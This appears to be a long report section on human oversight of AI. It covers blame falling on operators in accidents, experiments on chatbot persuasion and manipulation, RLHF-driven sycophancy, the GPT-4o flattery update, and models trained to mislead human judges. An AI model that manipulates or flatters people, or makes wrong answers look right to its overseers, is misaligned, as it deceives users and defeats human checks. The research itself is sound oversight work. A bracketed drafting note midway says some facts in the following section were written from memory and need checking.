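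They didn't manage it, partly because the plane made the situation hard to understand. One pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

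American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. The French investigators had also blamed insufficient training and the way the plane gave feedback. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Both junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated planes, so they had little practice at flying by hand, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

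The rules for certifying autopilots also pushed the blame towards the crew. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even if the handover itself causes a crash. That leaves only the pilot to blame.

Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes and had enough information to recover, but she objects that the coverage treated their mistakes as the whole explanation. Her cases show that this happens but not how often, and she doesn't think it always does. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error, a newspaper headline blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the error only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when the manufacturer had already been found at fault.

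Operators seem most likely to be blamed for an accident when it is sudden and public and they appear to have been able to prevent it. Human oversight deliberately creates the last condition by giving someone the power to step in. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking down. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, and he didn't rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators said in a preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking that might have stopped the car had been disabled. The driver may well have been careless, but someone else had decided to make her attention the last safeguard.

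### Feeling responsible and being held responsible

Elish writes about how others assign blame, which may differ from how responsible the blamed person feels. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. The explanation that delegating made cheating feel less wrong is therefore inferred from how people behaved. People who set the dial to "maximize profit" may have felt less responsible, or just as responsible but not much bothered because only a few cents were at stake.

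People don't seem to believe that a machine can take over their responsibility. In interviews for *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, participants generally said that only humans can be morally responsible, and that having someone accountable matters even more when a system is complex. But this is easier to say in an interview than to remember while setting a goal for a program.

Experiments on how outsiders assign blame give mixed results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an autonomous car less responsible for an accident than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash caused by automation more harshly. According to *Robots in the moral loop*, people blame humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. Most of these experiments compare a machine acting alone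 with a human acting alone, so they provide little evidence about Elish's cases, where a machine and a human share control and outsiders have to divide the blame.

Within a company, the two kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. Suppose a manager tells an AI sales agent to maximise revenue, an employee approves its messages before they go out, and the agent misleads customers. The manager chose the goal, but because his instruction was vague, he can say, perhaps sincerely, that he never asked for that. The company can point out that the employee approved every message, even though she had far less influence over what the agent did.

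A person can also be legally responsible for a machine without feeling in control of it. American aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though computers now do most of the flying. A pilot who has watched a screen for hours may feel like a passenger, but after a crash the law treats him as though he had been flying the whole time. Making him liable can improve safety only if he thinks about it while he can still act, and only if acting would help. If he is already confused about what the plane is doing, the threat of blame won't help him work out how to control it.

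*Who is controlling whom?*, which discusses AI in security decisions, also warns that people who keep the final say may become "moral scapegoats" for the AI's mistakes. It considers reversing the roles, so that an AI directs the operation and a human carries it out, because the person who acts would then also be morally responsible. That works only if the human is prepared to refuse. Köbis's human agents often refused when an instruction was plainly dishonest, but in Holbrook's experiment people mostly gave way when the machine told them they had misremembered what they saw.

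## How far can AI systems change what people believe and do?

The robot in Holbrook's drone experiment changed people's minds by doing little more than disagreeing with them. A chatbot can also give reasons and answer objections for as long as the other person keeps talking. Safeguards that rely on human judgement assume that people can recognise and resist an AI system working against their interests. A reviewer's power to refuse offers little protection if the system can talk her out of a correct objection.

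### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that the listener can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

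Suppose a chatbot is used to get a saver to leave a fund. If it truthfully tells him that the fund charges high fees, and doesn't hide why it is telling him, it persuades him rationally. If it frightens him into a hasty decision, it manipulates him, and if it invents a deadline to frighten him, it also deceives him.

The distinction matters for safety because an overseer should give way to an AI system when it is right. She is still doing her job if she weighs a good argument and changes her mind, but she no longer works as a check on the system if it manipulates her, even though she stays in her post.

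The line can be hard to draw. A chatbot that gives true facts but hides that it is trying to persuade fits neither description neatly, and several of the political experiments used chatbots of this kind. The EU's AI Act also draws the line differently, banning manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to, whereas Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm even when it fails. Their approach suits developers testing a model before release, because they can observe attempts at manipulation but not yet the consequences.

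### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The broadest evidence on political persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation.

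The researchers then compared ways to make the models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a newer one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most promising of 12 or more replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
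| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

Tailoring the message to each listener had the smallest effect, though many people had feared AI would persuade this way. Choosing among replies raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot, and a large developer's safeguards wouldn't stop it.

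The most persuasive methods tended to make the model give more checkable claims, and each additional claim went with a shift of about 0.3 points. But the claims also became less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation had under 6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

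The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. In principle, a developer could make a model both persuasive and accurate, but would have to check accuracy separately, because a test of persuasiveness won't reveal false claims.

### Against debaters and canvassers

A 9-point shift is hard to interpret unless we know what a person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including debaters and canvassers, in experiments with 6,923 listeners. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed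 for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
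| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It helped them only slightly, if at all.

The AI's advantage was speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The rules probably widened the gap, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers might do better.

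The same study provides the most direct evidence on whether people can tell when a persuader is misleading them. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. The listeners had little at stake and so little reason to check the claims, but a busy reviewer may not check much either.

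Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers again asked people from the contests with debaters and canvassers for their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

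### From opinions to actions

The same team also tested whether AI could raise money. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They gave about 21p more after talking to the AI, and 7p more after talking to a canvasser, than people who had discussed something unrelated.

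About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. But they had already made their first donations, and the fading of the effect didn't undo those. Likewise, if an AI system persuades someone to approve a dangerous command, second thoughts the next day don't matter much.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults took part in experiments using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Donations in the first experiment rose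 by only 8p.

The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't. Using facts about the issue to argue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

The researchers found no sign that the models and strategies that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They conclude that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and 8 in the other. With so few, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

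### Do manipulative tactics work better?

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was not told to use these tactics and was told not to deceive. The rest read a set of cards.

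In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not told to. On most measures, the two versions of the model changed people's beliefs and actions about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on outsiders with more. Both versions usually had more effect than the cards on policies and investments, but were much less effective on supplements. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

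A developer who monitors a model for manipulative phrases may therefore learn little about how much it influences people. But the study doesn't show that manipulation has no effect, because both versions of the model had a hidden goal and nobody talked to an honest adviser for comparison. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiment measured what a conversation adds to slanted information.

The study also couldn't test how well people resist being talked into something seriously harmful, because doing that to participants would be unethical. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and people risked only a small bonus, so nobody knows how far these results apply when the listener has a lot to lose.

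### What a few points mean

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved 100 and the rest didn't move. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any one person will respond. In the contest with debaters, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Some of these shifts may have been small, because a person who moves from 45 to 55 also changes sides.

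Whether AI persuasion changes an election depends as much on how many voters it reaches as on how strongly it affects each one. In an invented example, a million people vote and a candidate is 10,000 votes behind. Each voter who switches from her rival closes the gap by two votes, so she needs just over 5,000 to switch. If a conversation makes 5% of people switch, her campaign must hold about 100,000 conversations, or one for every ten voters. If only 14% of the effect remains by polling day, as it did for the AI after ten months, the campaign must hold over 700,000 conversations.

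A campaign would do better to hold its conversations in the last few days before an election or, if turnout works like the petitions, to use them to get its own supporters to vote. A rival with the same tools could cancel out some of the gains. But in a very close election, even a small campaign might change the result.

### Reasons for doubt

Researchers paid all these people to take part, and the conversations with debaters and their AI opponents typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most voters would give a campaign's chatbot. In the 2025 study, people could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations held their attention. Still, they had chosen to do a paid survey, and people who ignore political messages might not start a conversation.

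Evidence from outside such surveys is scarce. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. This shows that these groups think the method is worth trying, but it does not show that the method works.

Some sceptics go further and argue that targeted manipulation is an unreliable way to cause serious harm, whether a criminal or a misaligned AI system attempts it. They rely mostly on older research about people persuading people. Well-known techniques, such as getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one, have small effects on average, and political advertising has even smaller ones. The sceptics worry more about the long-term influence of AI companions, where users' attachment may matter more than the arguments they hear.

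The results from 2026 weaken this case but don't refute it. AI changed people's actions as well as their opinions, and it was better than professionals at raising money. But signing a petition and giving away a few pence are far smaller acts than committing a crime, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed. None of these experiments shows that an AI can reliably make a particular person do something they strongly oppose.

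However, an attacker may not need a method that works reliably. A plan that depends on persuading one guard will probably fail if he has a 3% chance of giving in. But if any one of 100 employees would do, and each independently has the same chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. In practice the employees might warn each other, which would lower the odds. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger when an attacker has to persuade one particular person than when he can keep trying new people.

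### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same persuasive power can do good. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in Science that talking with an AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and the AI responded to those reasons. The result surprised many psychologists, who thought that such beliefs met people's needs and so wouldn't change in response to facts.

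In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with variations in two studies totalling 2,193 people. In the second study, belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points out of 100, compared with 1.4 among people who talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Only 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it.

The researchers changed one feature at a time to see which mattered. The AI was about as persuasive when its replies were short or when the conversation was presented as a debate, and a single written message had most of the effect of a full conversation. The effect fell sharply only when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning, to 3.8 points from 10.9 in the standard version of that experiment.

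New conspiracy theories spread just after a shocking event, when facts are scarce. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief still fell by about 7 points more than in a control group. Evidence that this protected people against later theories was mixed. Participants in the Trump study were less inclined to suspect a hidden truth behind a second attempt on his life, but those in the Kirk study were no less likely to believe theories about a church attack a few weeks later.

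People with firm beliefs respond to evidence, which is encouraging, but they also respond to false evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models instructed to mislead raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as debunking conversations lowered it. The damage was reversible, and debunking had the larger effect on what people were willing to post online. Still, this kind of persuasion works because people follow what looks like good evidence, and they depend on whoever runs the model for its accuracy.

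### Do warnings and labels help?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Knowing this seems to offer little protection against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages shifted opinion by 9.74 points on average, and labeling the author as an AI or a human made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that, in conversations, chatbots that called themselves human were no more persuasive than those that called themselves AI, either immediately or five weeks later.

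Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do may reduce its influence more than labelling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about policies on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points.

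The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI, but they did not know its purpose.

The conspiracy experiments give a less hopeful result. When Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest protective effect, but the warning is unlikely to have halved the AI's influence. Perhaps people mind concealment more than persuasion, since this warning, unlike Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice, didn't mention that the AI had been told to hide its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't settle that, because they tested their notice only as a whole.

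Even the fuller notice left half the effect in place, and people may stop paying attention to it after seeing it many times. It would also make chatbots less persuasive when what they say is true, for example about a vaccine. The law can require a political campaign to write the notice honestly, but a fraudster will ignore the rule. If a model has picked up a goal that its developer doesn't know about, nobody can write the notice.

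## Is human approval a sound signal for training AI?

Training from human feedback may reward a chatbot for winning people over, even if nobody instructs it to. People may rate an answer highly because it flatters them or because they can't tell that it is wrong.

### From comparisons to a reward

Before this training, a language model has learned to continue text but not to be a helpful assistant. Developers have it write two or more answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer. Since people can't compare every answer the model writes, the developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict people's choices by giving each answer a score. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its original behavior.

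The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. To train the reward model, developers look for scores that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Some examples show how a preference among raters translates into a lead:

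| Share of raters who prefer A | A's lead in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

Raters might compare pairs of equally good answers in which one answer opens by calling the question brilliant. If they choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, flattery has changed only one choice in ten, but the reward model learns to add 0.41 to a flattering answer's score. Collecting many comparisons tends to cancel out raters' random mistakes, but not a taste they share.

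If few raters notice a subtle error, and they prefer the correct version only 55% of the time, the error lowers an answer's reward by 0.20. Assuming the effects of flattery and the error add up, a flattering answer with the error scores 0.21 higher than a plain correct one. But an obvious error that 90% of raters reject lowers the reward by more than flattery raises it. Flattery therefore distorts the reward most where raters find answers hardest to check.

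Training then turns raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong habit in the model. Suppose the model at first flatters in 20% of its answers, and for each question the developers have it write eight otherwise equally good answers and train it on the one that scores highest. For 83% of questions (1 − 0.8^8), at least one of the eight answers will flatter, and a flattering answer will win. These numbers are invented, and a strong penalty for drifting from the original model would slow the change.

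### When people prefer the worse adviser

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 models and people responded to requests for personal advice. On ordinary questions, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, which seems to mean percentage points, since the paper's chart shows each model's difference from the human rate.

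The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers also took 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human rate is zero only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have given 50%. The models judged these disputes badly, but measuring how far they favour the user would also require posts in which the community sided with the poster. The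 researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed it. On seven-point scales, those whose chatbot took their side felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

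This comparison is less fair than it sounds, because the opposing chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might have liked a balanced adviser just as much as the flattering one. Some of them were probably also in the right, in which case the chatbot that agreed with them gave the better advice. The other two experiments address this second problem by using disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants who imagined themselves in that position still rated the reply that took their side higher.

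### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a wider set of harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's true values, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a plot against him, or write all of a user's romantic messages for her to send unchanged.

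Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for the other two kinds of harm was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% on software development.

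These estimates are rough because a model did the classifying. Its ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

To see whether users disliked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs, often statements of regret, that users had acted against their values. But ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. People can't mark down a conversation for giving them a false belief if they still hold that belief.

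This doesn't prove that users preferred the harmful replies. They rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. A user might give a thumbs-up because Claude was patient with her for two hours, and she might have preferred an equally patient conversation without the harmful advice.

The researchers therefore also tested a reward model directly. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the reward model pick the best answer from samples of increasing size. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers, their share among its picks should have risen as the samples grew, but it barely changed.

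That is better than the users' ratings would suggest. This reward model came from training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, which seems to have kept users' taste from becoming a strong bias. But the reward model didn't penalize such answers either, so it would do little to correct a model that already gives them. The prompts were artificial, and other companies' reward models may do better or worse.

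### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update for which the company gave users' ratings a larger role in training. The update, released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

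In passages quoted by Willison (2025) and in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In a hypothetical case where flattery lowered an answer's main score by 0.3 and raised its thumbs score by 0.5, flattery would raise the total score only if the thumbs score carried more than 37.5% of the weight. A modest change in the weights can therefore change whether the model learns to flatter, even if users' tastes stay the same.

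*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem and that the company launched the update because it did well in A/B tests, which compare how users react to two versions. But users' reactions had also shaped the training. If flattery wins a thumbs-up, it will probably also do well in an A/B test, so the test was a poor way to catch it.

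The episode is the clearest public case of a developer blaming user approval for a model's bad behaviour, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part". In its first statement, reposted by a user on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users' complaints also helped expose the problem. Their quick clicks on single answers had been a poor guide, but their judgement was much more useful once they had seen many answers and could say what was wrong.

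### Judging answers that are hard to check

Users could recognise the flattery once they had seen enough of it, but they may never recognise an error in a long proof or a complicated program. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback about reading questions and programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were no more correct, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Nobody had asked the models to mislead people, but the training gave a wrong answer that looked right the same reward as a right one.

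The models were small and the judges were short of time, so the numbers are weak evidence about today's systems. But the same thing can happen whenever it is easier for a model to make an answer look better than to improve it. Researchers working on scalable oversight are looking for ways to help people, or weaker AI systems, supervise systems that know more than they do.

One method is debate between two AI systems, which Irving and Askell wanted to test with human judges. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can point out its flaws. In simpler forms of assistance, a model criticises an answer or suggests what to check.

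Experiments have often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and researchers assign it the wrong one half the time. Debate did better in several of them. But a model that is usually right is harder to beat, because a judge who simply follows it will also usually be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, knew of no published study in which human judges using a method like debate had beaten judges who saw only the answer and argument that a modern leading model chose for itself.

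They ran two experiments of their own. Participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, once alone and again after talking to a chatbot. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's original answer was right on exactly three of the four, or 75%. People got 55% right alone and 71% after the conversation.

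Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Overall, they were not clearly more accurate than the other participants, but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, since an overseer is there to catch errors, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

Participants still missed most of the AI's errors. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI had got wrong, and only 72 of them, or 38%, ended up with the right answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about one in five of all 192 errors, the participant had caught the chatbot contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. An AI that never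 contradicts itself would be harder to catch this way.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks and were paid $17.50 a question. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help, so better suggestions might have worked.

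After their research, both groups became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of people who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who expects the AI to be right may confirm one of its claims and take this as support for its conclusion.

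That may be part of the explanation, but the experiment can't separate it from the difficulty of the task. If the available web pages make the wrong answer look right, careful, unbiased people will also grow more confident in it. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer and got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. The results don't show that seeing the AI's answer made people less accurate overall, though ten people are too few to rule it out. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people who saw the AI's answer, and two did worse than nearly all of them, so accuracy may depend more on who the judge is than on which aid they use.

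An older study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people who could talk to a model did better than people or the model alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they continued beyond a single exchange. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and following the model on the rest, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

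### Could careless approvals train worse agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, worry that careless approval could lead to more careless approval. A tired user approves an agent's plan without reading it properly. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the agent to get more approvals. The agent learns to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which give the next user even less reason to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer wants careful approval but measures only whether users approve.

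If we apply Anthropic's figures to the earlier example of 1,000 permission requests, 10 of them harmful, people refuse about 14% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. A developer who trained an agent on these decisions would still teach it to avoid harm, because people refuse harmful requests nearly five times as often. But after 50 or more prompts, people refuse only about 5% of the harmful requests. If they still refuse 3% of the harmless ones, they approve harmful requests only two percentage points less often than harmless ones. A confident summary that raised approval of a harmful request by three points would more than offset that difference.

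Evidence supports some parts of the loop. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, people in several experiments preferred pleasing answers, and OpenAI trained a model on its users' ratings. But no direct evidence shows that the whole loop occurs, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it a potential one. They point out that developers often evaluate agents by completed tasks and user disapproval. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that anyone trains agents on hurried permission clicks.

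A developer could test for this loop by training one copy of an agent on approvals from early in people's sessions and another on approvals from late in them. If the second copy wrote plans that were easier to approve but more often harmful, and users checked those plans less, that would be evidence for the loop. The GPT-4o update gives only limited reassurance that users would notice in time, because flattery is visible in the answer itself, whereas an agent's summary may hide a harmful action.

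### What developers use besides approval

Developers can reply that they no longer rely on approval alone. They write down principles for how a model should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a model specification, and use them to generate training examples. They can also use AI feedback, in which an AI system compares answers against the principles. The AI system doesn't get tired, and a developer can tell it to ignore flattery. Sharma and colleagues agree that training has moved well beyond human feedback but say that such feedback still plays a central role.

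A written rule against flattery should help because everyone knows what to look for. It helps less with errors that nobody can detect, since somebody still has to check whether the AI judge is right. That judge may also have learned its standards partly from human ratings. Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models too. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the shift to AI feedback also makes it harder to count on people to correct a model. They want developers to keep checking approval against independent measures of how well people oversee the system.

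Direct tests are probably the easiest improvement. A developer can give a new model a set of disputes in which the user is clearly in the wrong and count how often it takes the user's side. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such tests before release. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model instead, which can show what training is likely to encourage before it changes the model. Both kinds of test require someone to think of the fault first, so a model could pass a test for flattery and still mislead people in some other way.

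Expert raters can spot errors that ordinary users miss and faults that no test covers, but this helps only if the developer listens to them. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model seemed slightly "off". The company went ahead anyway because users in the A/B tests liked it.

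## What does long-term dependence on AI do to people?

[Note: the pages supplied for this section don't cover several topics it was asked to include. The lawsuits, OpenAI's weekly figures, the GPT-4o withdrawals, the 2025 teenage survey and the companion laws in California and New York are given from memory and should be checked against sources. For China, the section has only the December 2025 draft, also from memory; whether and how it became law needs a source.]

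A person who uses an AI system every day for years may lose a skill or come to need the system's company, whereas the damage from a flattering answer may end with the conversation. Deskilling can leave a person less competent to oversee the system, and emotional dependence, a reliance on the system for comfort or company that the person finds hard to reduce, can leave her less free to stop using it. The two can occur separately. A programmer who can't find an error in her AI's code may still be free to switch to another AI, and someone who confides in a chatbot every night may see its faults clearly but be unable to give it up.

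### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the system arrived and 22.4% afterwards. If the patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about 6 more patients out of every 100 once the AI had been introduced.

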